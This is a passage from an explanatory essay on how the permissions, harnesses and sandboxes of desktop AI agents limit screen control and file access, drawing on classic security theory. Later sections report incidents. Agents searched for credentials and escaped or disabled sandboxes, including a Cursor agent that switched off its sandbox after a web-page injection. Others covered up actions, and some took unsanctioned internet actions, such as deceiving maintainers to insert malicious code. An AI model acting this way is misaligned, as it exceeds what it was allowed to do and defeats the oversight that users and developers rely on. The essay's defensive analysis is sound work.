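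Codex uses the same separation for its shell commands. Windows can run several desktops in one login, and a program can send input only to windows on its own desktop. OpenAI puts sandboxed commands on a private desktop by default, so a script that Codex runs there can't click on the user's open applications. Users can turn this off for programs that don't work with it. The private desktop doesn't restrict Codex's screen control, which has to work on the same desktop as the user's applications.

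### X11 and Wayland on Linux

X11, the older of the two common systems for displaying windows on Linux, lets any program that can connect to the display capture every window, record every keystroke and send clicks to any other program. Its designers in the 1980s assumed that a user could trust all the programs on the screen.

Wayland, which most major Linux desktops now use by default, gives each program access only to its own windows and input. To capture the screen or control the pointer, a program normally has to request permission through the desktop, which prompts the user. The user can often choose to share only one window.

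Wayland's isolation has gaps, though. Older programs written for X11 run on it through a compatibility layer and can still watch one another. Linux desktops also usually let every program the user runs, without a prompt like the Mac's, read and operate other applications through the accessibility interface meant for screen readers. Keeping an agent's commands away from other windows therefore requires a sandbox that also blocks the sockets for X11 and the accessibility interface.

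### One permission for every application

OpenAI states that the macOS permissions for screen control "are separate from app approvals in Codex". The macOS permissions let Codex see and operate applications, and the app approvals determine which ones it may use. OpenClaw also separates a Mac's permissions from the agent's own tool approvals.

Suppose a user asks Codex to add up some figures in Calculator. Codex asks for permission to use Calculator, and the user clicks Allow. This doesn't change the two macOS permissions the user granted when setting up the feature, which give Codex's application control of the whole desktop. If Codex's model then tries to click in the password manager, Codex's harness has to stop it. heise online's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* says the two permissions let the application do essentially anything on the computer.

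A harness can do this job well, but a bug in it exposes every application. It also restricts only the actions that pass through it. For the command-line version of Claude Code, Anthropic tells users to check that their terminal application has the Mac's Screen Recording permission. Because the terminal holds that permission, other programs that the user starts there may get it too. A shell command could then take its own screenshot, including the applications that Claude Code had hidden, unless the sandbox prevented it.

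A user can reduce this risk by running an agent with screen control in one terminal application and using another for everything else, as with Full Disk Access. Withdrawing the two permissions when the agent no longer needs them also helps. Removing an application from Codex's own list does not change what macOS allows.

### The change in macOS 27.3

In macOS 27.2, a single setting, Device Control and Data Access, covers controlling other applications, recording the screen, monitoring the keyboard, sending email and more. A test version of macOS 27.3, which Apple released to developers on 16 November 2026, splits it into two settings. The public release was expected in December, according to International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*.

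One half, Accessibility, is for assistive technology such as screen readers, whose developers have to apply to Apple. The other half, System & App Protection Override, is for programs that automate the Mac, and it lets the user choose which applications each one may control. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) repeats 9to5Mac's example of a user who gives an agent access to Mail but not to Messages.

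If this works as described, macOS will enforce a limit that previously depended on each harness. The limit would hold even if the harness had a bug, and it should cover scripts the agent runs as well as its control of the screen. It would also partly address Alpert's complaint that users have no good way to give an agent access to everything except the password manager.

Michael Tsai, a Mac developer, found the first version confusing. His *System & App Protection Override* (2026) describes two choices for each program. The user can pick individual applications for it to control, or click Override System Protections and let it "Control your entire Mac and all apps". The old Accessibility pane still says that programs can "control apps as if they were you", so Tsai couldn't tell how Apple had divided the powers between that pane and the new setting. He also points out that a program without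 Full Disk Access can reach some of the same data by controlling other applications.

The new version of macOS also shows a blue indicator in the menu bar while one program controls another, so a user can see that something is working in the background, although 9to5Mac has already published a way to hide it. macOS can also make a program ask each time it needs access, but people tend to stop reading repeated prompts.

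Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, had wanted fewer alerts so that agents could work without "constant babysitting". He complained that he had a Mac with no data to protect and still couldn't use it unattended to build iPhone applications. The objection is fair for a computer that only runs agents, and the full override seems meant for such cases. On a computer with the owner's mail and passwords, choosing the applications one by one is worth the trouble.

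People who already use agents may not notice these changes. According to ifun's *macOS 27.3*, the changes affect only new requests, and existing permissions stay in force. An agent that already controls the whole Mac will keep that control until the user revokes it. Apple also documents Terminal commands that turn off the new warnings and some of the new controls.

### What the harness does

Until users can rely on macOS to limit an agent's access to each application, the harness has to control what the model sees and where it can click.

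When Claude Code needs to use an application, it shows a prompt with the application's name, any extra access requested, such as the clipboard, and the number of other applications it will hide. It hides them so that Claude works only with the approved applications. Hidden windows don't appear in screenshots, and Claude can't click on them by mistake. The hidden applications reappear when Claude finishes its turn.

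Hiding windows gets in the way of anyone using the same computer, so on macOS 15 or later Anthropic has Cowork use background windows by default, without taking over the pointer or keyboard. Claude generally waits while the user is typing, and asks before it first takes over the full screen in a session. Working in the background is more convenient, but it also makes the user less likely to see Claude click on the wrong thing. On Windows, Codex has to work in the foreground and moves the user's own pointer, which is disruptive but hard to overlook.

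Another option is to capture only one window. OpenWork's *Use desktop apps* describes a Mac agent that opens the application, selects a window and sends the model nothing else from the screen. ChatGPT has a similar feature, Appshots, that lets users share a window by hand. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, an Appshot contains a picture of the front window and any text the application makes available. This text may include parts of a document that are scrolled out of view, so a user who checks only the visible part may share more than intended.

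A harness can also limit what the agent does in a window. One version of OpenWork's instructions describes three levels of approval:

- With "Read a window", the agent gets text and screenshots but can't click or type.
- With "Use app controls", it can also press the buttons and fill in the fields that the application makes available to assistive technology.
- With "Use mouse and keyboard", it can do anything in the window, but only while the window is in front.

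Each approval covers one window and lasts at most 15 minutes. Having three levels is much better than a single Allow button, because a user can let the agent read a figure without letting it change the figure. But in the other version of the instructions, OpenWork says there are no approval prompts beyond the Mac's own permissions. macOS gives the agent's application the same access in both versions, so a developer can add or remove all three levels in an ordinary update.

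The harness must also keep the agent from interfering with the user's controls. Claude Code leaves its own window out of screenshots and reserves the Escape key for stopping Claude. It also lets only one session use the screen at a time, because two agents clicking on the same desktop could each act on a screenshot that the other had made outdated.

A single agent can have this problem too. The model may take several seconds to respond to a screenshot, and in that time a dialog box may appear where the button was. The harness can check which application is under the pointer just before it clicks, but this doesn't help if the dialog box belongs to the approved application, and a click meant for "Next" could land on "Delete".

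### A link that opens another application

Suppose a user has approved Mail but not Chrome, and asks Claude to find out when a parcel will arrive. Claude opens the courier's message in Mail and clicks "Track your parcel".

The click is allowed because it lands in an approved application. Mail passes the web address to macOS, which opens it in Chrome, the user's default browser. Chrome then loads the page with the user's session cookies, as it would if the user had clicked.

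Anthropic acknowledges that it can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Claude fails at the task because it can't read the tracking page, but the website still receives a request from the user's browser. This is harmless for a parcel, but some links do something as soon as they open, such as cancelling a subscription or confirming a new email address for an account. Some websites guard against this by asking for another click on the page, which Claude couldn't make, but others don't.

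macOS can't easily prevent this by watching what Claude does, because Claude never sends Chrome anything. Mail asks for the page, and Mail is allowed to open links, so it becomes another confused deputy. The same thing can happen with any application that opens, starts or controls others:

| Approved application | What an agent may reach through it |
|---|---|
| Mail or a chat program | The default browser, and whatever opens the attachments |
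| Finder | Any file the user can open, and any application |
| A code editor | A shell, through the editor's terminal or a command that builds the project |
| A spreadsheet program | Other files, through its Open dialog, and scripts stored in the spreadsheet |
| System Settings | The permissions and security settings of other applications |

Claude Code displays a warning before the user approves Finder, System Settings, a terminal or a code editor. It displays no such warning for Mail or the spreadsheet program, although a spreadsheet program with Full Disk Access can also open nearly everything.

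The Open dialog is a particular problem on a Mac because macOS treats choosing a file there as the user's permission to open it. An agent that operates the dialog could choose the file itself.

These applications also run outside the agent's sandbox. When Codex edits a file with a shell command, the kernel checks the command against the sandbox's limits. If Codex opens the same file in TextEdit and types the change, TextEdit saves it with TextEdit's own permissions. OpenAI also warns that edits made through desktop applications may not appear in Codex's review pane until they are on disk and part of the project, so the user may notice them later. Turning on screen control therefore weakens a strict sandbox for every file that an approved application can change.

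A harness could pause and ask the user what to do whenever an unapproved application comes to the front. In the parcel link example, it would pause only after the link had opened Chrome, but that would still be better than letting the agent continue. Setting a browser with no saved logins as the default while the agent works would protect the user more, because the link would open without the user's sessions.

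### Codex on a locked Mac

Programs keep running when a Mac's screen is locked, including an agent's shell commands. But the agent can't control applications through the screen, because its clicks and keystrokes go to the lock screen instead. People who wanted Codex to use their applications while they were out had to leave the Mac unlocked, which heise online rightly calls insecure.

OpenAI announced locked use in May 2026 as a way around this. When the user turns it on in Codex's settings, Codex installs an authorization plug-in, a component that Apple allows to take part in unlocking the Mac. The user can then lock the Mac and start a task from a phone.

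When the task needs an application, Codex sends the plug-in a request to unlock the screen. The plug-in allows this only briefly and during an active task, and OpenAI says that other applications can't use it to unlock the computer. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026), the cover that Codex puts over the screen displays "Codex is Using Your Mac" and a prompt to press a key to unlock it. Pressing a key locks the Mac again, and Codex can't unlock it until the owner unlocks it by hand.

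These conditions mostly protect against a person who walks up to the computer. They don't limit what Codex does in the applications it may use. OpenAI advises users to stay present for tasks involving accounts, payments or passwords. A user in another city can hardly do that, but can follow the task and stop it from the phone.

A thief with the unlocked phone could presumably also get into the Mac by sending Codex a task, which the Mac would treat as the owner's. Anyone who turns on locked use should put very few applications on the list that Codex may always use, and leave the password manager locked.

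At launch, OpenAI didn't offer locked use or screen control in the European Economic Area, Britain or Switzerland. Windows had no equivalent of locked use in late May 2026. *Codex Computer Use on Windows* suggests running Codex in a virtual machine instead, so that the user can keep working on the real desktop. This also keeps the agent out of the applications there, as long as the user doesn't sign in to everything again inside the virtual machine.

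### Connectors and App Intents

An application's developer can also give an agent a separate interface with a fixed list of actions, so the agent doesn't need to see the window or operate its controls.

A connector limits an agent to certain actions in an online service. If a mail connector lets an agent search messages and create drafts but not change the account's settings, an agent that has only the connector can't change them, even if a planted instruction tells it to. The service receives a structured request instead of a click at a certain position, so it can check the request, record it or ask the user to confirm. Connectors are also faster. Anthropic says that getting messages through a Slack connector takes seconds, while finding them on the screen takes much longer and fails more often.

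Apple's App Intents does something similar for applications on Apple devices. A developer describes each action the application offers, such as "Add invoice", and the information the action needs, such as a customer, a date and an amount. Siri and Shortcuts, Apple's tool for combining actions, can then carry out these actions. The developer can require confirmation for an action or block it while the device is locked.

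If Ana's accounting program offered the intents "Add invoice" and "Get monthly total", an agent could do most of her bookkeeping without seeing the rest of the accounts. Agents from other companies can't use every intent directly, but a Mac user can put one action into a shortcut and let the agent run that shortcut from the command line.

| | Screen control | Scripted commands on a Mac | Connector or App Intent |
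|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Anything the user can do in the window | Any command the application supports | Only the actions the developer offers |
| What the agent sees | Everything in the window | The data it asks for, which may be everything | The result of each action |
| Who has to do the work | Nobody | The application's developer | The developer of the application or connector |
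| Main cost | Slow, error-prone and very broad | One permission covers every command | Many applications and tasks have none |

The last drawback is why agents use the screen at all. A developer has little reason to write an action that few customers want, and an old program may have no developer left. A company may also prefer that people use its own application, where it can show them ads or sell them something.

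A connector can still be too broad. One that can search a whole mailbox and send mail gives a misled agent all it needs to send private messages to a stranger. A connector that runs on the user's computer often also has the user's full access. Codex users can reduce that risk by confining an MCP server with Codex's sandbox command, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example.

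A connector's short list of actions restricts an agent only if the user also blocks broader access. Cowork tries connectors first, but if screen control is on and no connector or other tool can do the job, Claude may use the screen. If the mail connector can't change the account's settings, Claude could open the mail application and change them there. To limit an agent to the connector's actions, the user has to deny it access to both the mail application and the mail website.

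## Do the restrictions hold when a capable agent works against them?

An agent that switches from a limited connector to the mail application may only be trying to finish its task. A restriction that prevents accidents can therefore fail when an agent looks for a way around it, and a more capable agent may find workarounds that the developers missed.

Computer scientists studied this problem in the 1970s, when many people shared one computer and any of them might write a program to get at the others' data. They worked out what requirements a restriction must meet to hold against someone trying to defeat it. The restrictions on today's local agents meet only some of those requirements.

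### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents the advice of a panel that worried most about a legitimate user who writes hostile programs. Existing systems couldn't withstand such a user because their designers had expected only accidents.

The panel's answer was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can take the form of a table, called an access matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell holds rights such as "read" or "write". Anderson gives three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

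- Every attempt has to go through it.
- No program can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

He applied them to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own part of memory. But when a program needed to read a disk, the operating system read it with the hardware check suspended, so the hardware didn't check every attempted access. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor didn't help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely. Hired attackers had also broken into the operating system several times, so it couldn't protect itself from tampering.

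Anderson didn't think such attacks could ever show a system to be secure. If they fail, the system may be secure or the attackers may not have been good enough. The same applies to tests of AI agents. In the Trajectory Labs test, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models. Even if those attempts had been a random sample of all attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% (3 ÷ 720, at 95% confidence). The test sets no upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who keeps changing their approach.

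A deny list in the harness doesn't control what a permitted command does once it runs, and the agent can tamper with the list if it can edit the harness's settings, as the coding agent Amp could. A kernel sandbox handles both problems much better. But the kernels of Windows, macOS and Linux are far larger than GCOS III, so nobody can rule out a flaw in them.

Anderson's monitor must also identify whom a program is acting for. The kernel doesn't distinguish an agent running under Ana's account from Ana herself, so even a perfect monitor would let the agent do whatever she may do. Running the agent in a sandbox or under a separate account gives the monitor a different set of rights to check.

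### The confinement problem

A reference monitor controls what a program may open, but not what the program then does with the data. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to somebody else's program but doesn't want the program's owner to receive it. The customer can tell from the output if the program does its work badly, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

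Lampson described three ways a program can leak data. It can store the data somewhere the program's owner can read later, such as a temporary file. It can hide data in output it has to produce anyway, such as the bill for its services. Or it can use a covert channel, which is something never meant to carry information. For example, it can vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program can measure the load.

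A program can't leak data if it is forbidden to call any other program, but Lampson considered this restriction "quite impractical", because a program can hardly do anything without the operating system. A more practical rule is that a confined program may call only programs that are trustworthy or also confined. Local agents often break this rule, for example when a sandboxed command can reach Docker's background service, or when an unsandboxed code editor runs what the agent has written.

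Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between uses. Many agents save notes or old conversations, so one that reads bank statements without a network connection may still have the figures when the user later turns the network on.

Where blocking a channel completely is impractical, Lampson suggested limiting how much it can carry. He estimated that a bill in a fixed format could carry only a few bits or tens of bits. A random 20-character password, drawn from the 94 printable characters on a keyboard, contains about 131 bits (20 × log₂ 94). Leaking it through a channel that carries ten bits a day would take about two weeks, and a key that expires after an hour would be useless by then.

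An agent's ordinary channels carry far more than that. A single email can hold all 150 of Ana's passwords, and so can the prompt that the harness sends to the model's server. If an agent is allowed to write to strangers in its own words, closing its covert channels does little to protect the passwords, and it is far more effective to keep the agent from reading them.

### Predicting what an agent could reach

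Permissions also change as users approve requests, share folders and install add-ons, and each change can lead to others. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an algorithm could predict which permissions might result.

Their model starts with an access matrix and a fixed set of commands. A command checks whether certain rights are in the matrix. If they are, it adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes users and files. A command that lets Ana share her files with an agent would look roughly like this:

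```
command SHARE(ana, agent, file)
    if own in (ana, file)
    then enter read into (agent, file)
end
```

Here, a system is safe if no series of commands can give an untrusted program a right that it shouldn't have. Suppose Ana's agent can't read her tax return. If SHARE is the only command, it's easy to see that the system isn't safe, because the agent gets access as soon as Ana, or any program acting as Ana, uses SHARE.

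Harrison and colleagues proved that when more complicated commands are allowed, no algorithm can decide safety correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix. In their proof, the matrix represents the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that decided safety in every case could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

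Despite this result, a particular system may be safe, and it may be possible to prove it. Harrison and colleagues compare their result with one about grammars. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether some sentence has two readings, but people have proved that the grammars of particular programming languages are unambiguous. Harrison and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides safety whenever each command makes only one change to the matrix, although they call such systems "not terribly realistic". *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, describes another system from the same year, by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, in which the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size.

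A sandbox with fixed rules is simpler than any of these. If nothing can add a right while the agent works, an agent that can't read the tax return at the start can't read it at the end, and you can confirm this by checking the matrix once. The problem gets harder when the agent can ask to run a command outside the sandbox or can edit a settings file. What the agent could reach then depends partly on what the user will click, which no analysis of the software can determine.

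### A kernel with a proof

The seL4 microkernel shows that a monitor can be small enough to check completely. A microkernel does only the most basic jobs of an operating system and leaves the rest to other programs. seL4's developers used formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) still ranks seL4 as the leading practical result in the field.

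The developers later proved that the kernel also controls where information can flow, building on an earlier proof that the code follows its specification. According to *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement*, the newer proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code rather than a simplified model of them. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that it took 27,756 lines of proof and about 51 months of one person's work. The proof applies only if the kernel is configured as it requires.

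Even this proof doesn't solve the whole confinement problem. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that it covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, so a program might still use one of Lampson's covert channels and pass on information by varying how long something takes.

Consumer laptops don't run on seL4. If the work grew only in proportion to the code, the same proof for a kernel a thousand times as large would take 4,250 person-years. AI may reduce the work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) is about using AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The skill that helps an agent get around a restriction could therefore also help developers prove that the restriction can't be bypassed.

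### Five limits against three kinds of harm

How well a limit works depends on whether the agent is making a mistake, following an outsider's instructions, or knowingly trying to get past the limit to complete its task.

| Limit | The agent makes a mistake | An outsider misleads the agent | The agent pursues its task past the limit | What greater skill changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Often prevents it | Often helps, but the attacker can keep trying new wordings | Unreliable, because the same model decides whether to stop | Fewer mistakes and better resistance to planted text, but also more ways to finish a forbidden task |
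| Rule in the harness | Stops the listed action | Stops the listed action, but not another with the same result | Holds until the agent tries another route | The agent finds other routes sooner |
| Operating system sandbox | Stops anything outside the limits | The same, but everything inside the limits is exposed | Holds unless the agent can turn it off, use a program outside it or exploit a flaw | The agent may find gaps and flaws that a weaker one would miss |
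| Separate account or machine | Protects whatever the user kept off it | The same, but shared files and accounts are exposed | Holds unless a flaw, the network or a shared login leads back | The same as for a sandbox, usually with fewer gaps to find |
| Key not present | The agent can't leak the key | The same | The agent can't use that key, but may look for another | Almost nothing for the key itself, but the agent may be better at finding or asking for a substitute |

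An agent's skill matters most when the restriction is a rule in the harness. If a command fails, a weak agent may give up or report the error, while a stronger one may try several other commands that do the same job, without treating this as getting around a rule.

Skill helps an agent get past a sandbox only if the sandbox has a weakness. If the kernel correctly blocks access to a file, a more skillful request won't open it. But the sandbox may have an off switch the agent can reach, a helper program that runs outside it, or a flaw in the kernel, and a more capable agent is more likely to find one of these.

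An agent's skill helps it least when the key isn't on the computer. An encrypted volume with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. The password that unlocks the volume may be much weaker. Eight lowercase letters allow only about 209 billion combinations, although encryption software deliberately slows down guessing. An agent could also give the user a plausible reason to unlock the volume, and most users approve most requests.

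### What agents have done past their limits

The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's April 2026 account of the model's abilities and behaviour in tests, reports that earlier versions of the model searched for credentials and tried to get round sandboxes and increase their own permissions. In several cases they gained access to resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive security work, because of its large increase in capabilities.

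The system card gives a rate for a related behaviour, in which the model covers up something it has done. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none from the final version, though Anthropic warns that the rate may be higher in other uses. This is one of the few figures from ordinary work, but it counts only cover-ups, so it wouldn't include a model that takes a credential openly and mentions it in its final message.

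Anthropic recorded some increase in overly agentic behaviour when an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, controlled a computer. The increase wasn't large enough to affect the company's assessment of whether to release the model.

Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models got into real systems belonging to others without authorization. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. The search missed some transcripts, and only after finding these in August did the company discover the fourth incident, which had happened in January with an early version of Opus 4.6. A laptop owner who skims the agent's final message could easily miss such an incident, since a developer with complete records took seven months to notice one.

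Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. One model took nearly all of these actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
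|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

In its most serious action, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using false identities to deceive the project's maintainers. One of them refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it. The behaviour began on 25 July and continued until 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped the runs within an hour.

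AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. Agents went beyond the task in some runs with correct instructions too, so the error doesn't fully explain their behaviour. AISI hadn't told them to leave real people alone, since it had expected the models' training to ensure that. It still doesn't know when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

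No agent escaped AISI's sandbox or tried to. The harm came through the internet access that AISI had allowed.

### A sandbox that the agent switched off

In October 2026, researchers at Forever Security reported that an agent did remove a limit. They had tested the browsers built into five AI coding tools, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*. In Cursor, a web page hid a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button. The agent asked to run the command, and the user approved it by pressing Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, but the agent then turned off the sandbox and ran the command again, although the page contained no instruction to do so.

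The researchers' command only opened Calculator, but an attacker could have started any program with the user's full privileges. The attack depends on the model and doesn't always work. Help Net Security gives no success rate. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October, three weeks after Forever Security reported it.

This case combines two of the three kinds of harm. An outsider misled the agent, and the agent then kept trying until the attack got past a barrier the outsider may not have known about. In Anderson's terms, the sandbox checked the command correctly but wasn't safe from tampering. A developer can fix that by keeping the switch out of the agent's reach, much as Claude Code's strict sandbox mode does.

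The same researchers also found a problem in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop that had nothing to do with the agent's persistence. If the user clicked a link to a certain kind of file in a project, the file could read the rest of the disk and send out what it found. In their test, it collected SSH keys and `.env` files. The apps' built-in browsers had weaker rules than ordinary browsers so that the agent could preview the user's projects.

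Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's reports because users first have to confirm that they trust the project. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that "everyone just hits 'Trust'", since the tools are unusable otherwise. Anthropic accepted a report from another company, Noma Security, filed a day after Forever's. By 29 October, Codex and VS Code still had no fix, and OpenAI hadn't answered a report it received on 27 July.

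### From a security test to a laptop

These tests don't measure how often agents cause harm in everyday use. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs on a difficult hacking task, with its filters off and in some cases with faulty instructions. Those conditions don't apply when a user asks an agent to sort invoices. AISI notes that the models it tested aren't commercially available in that configuration, and it knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

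Some of the test conditions are common on laptops, though. Most laptops are connected to the internet, and many users let their agents use it. Everyday tasks also sometimes turn out to be impossible, for example when a login has expired or a file is missing. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, which fits what the agent in Anthropic's incident log did. A laptop also has no security team watching its traffic.

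The Cursor finding is more relevant to consumers because it involves a product that people use at work, with its sandbox on. But researchers built the malicious web page, and without a success rate, it's unclear how often users would encounter the problem.

A useful figure for laptop owners would count every attempt by an agent to get round a limit during ordinary tasks, with the settings that most people use. Even if this happened in only one in a million sessions, a product with ten million sessions a day would have about ten cases a day, though the risk to any one user would still be tiny.

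### Are the limits failing, or are they missing?

One reading of this evidence is that software limits fail as agents become more skilled. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview reached resources that Anthropic had meant to withhold, and Cursor's agent disabled its own sandbox. Weizman thinks organisations should assume an agent may try to get round its safeguards, and says his team has seen other agents do so without asking permission. Bengio and colleagues describe behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge in safety testing. They also report that new models have abruptly raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. If agents can find flaws at that rate, an unchanged sandbox that works this year might fail next year.

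The other reading is that most of these failures came from gaps in coverage or unnecessary permissions, which developers can fix. AISI's agents used an internet connection they had been free to use. Comet's agent took passwords from a vault the user had left unlocked. The built-in browsers read the disk because their limits didn't cover everything on a page. Cursor's agent could reach the off switch. Bengio and colleagues also write that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods. AISI's remedy is to restrict internet access more tightly, as it did in all its other evaluations.

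The second reading fits the known cases better. Among those with a clear cause, only the flaw in Cowork's old virtual machine involved a break in a strong barrier, and human researchers found that flaw. No agent in these cases defeated a sandbox that was set up correctly, covered what it was meant to protect and gave the agent no way to switch it off.

But a gap that developers can fix can still do harm until they fix it. Forever Security found faults in all five of the products it tested, and two of the companies thought a trust prompt was enough protection. A weak agent might run for years without using such a gap. As agents improve, developers have to find the gaps sooner, so more skilled agents make existing limits less reliable even if they never break a sound one.

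Testers could help decide between the readings by giving successive models the same task in the same sandbox, with narrow permissions and no off switch, and making the task impossible to finish inside it. If newer models got out more often, that would support the first reading. AISI's runs can't be used for this because the agents already had internet access and never tried to leave the sandbox.
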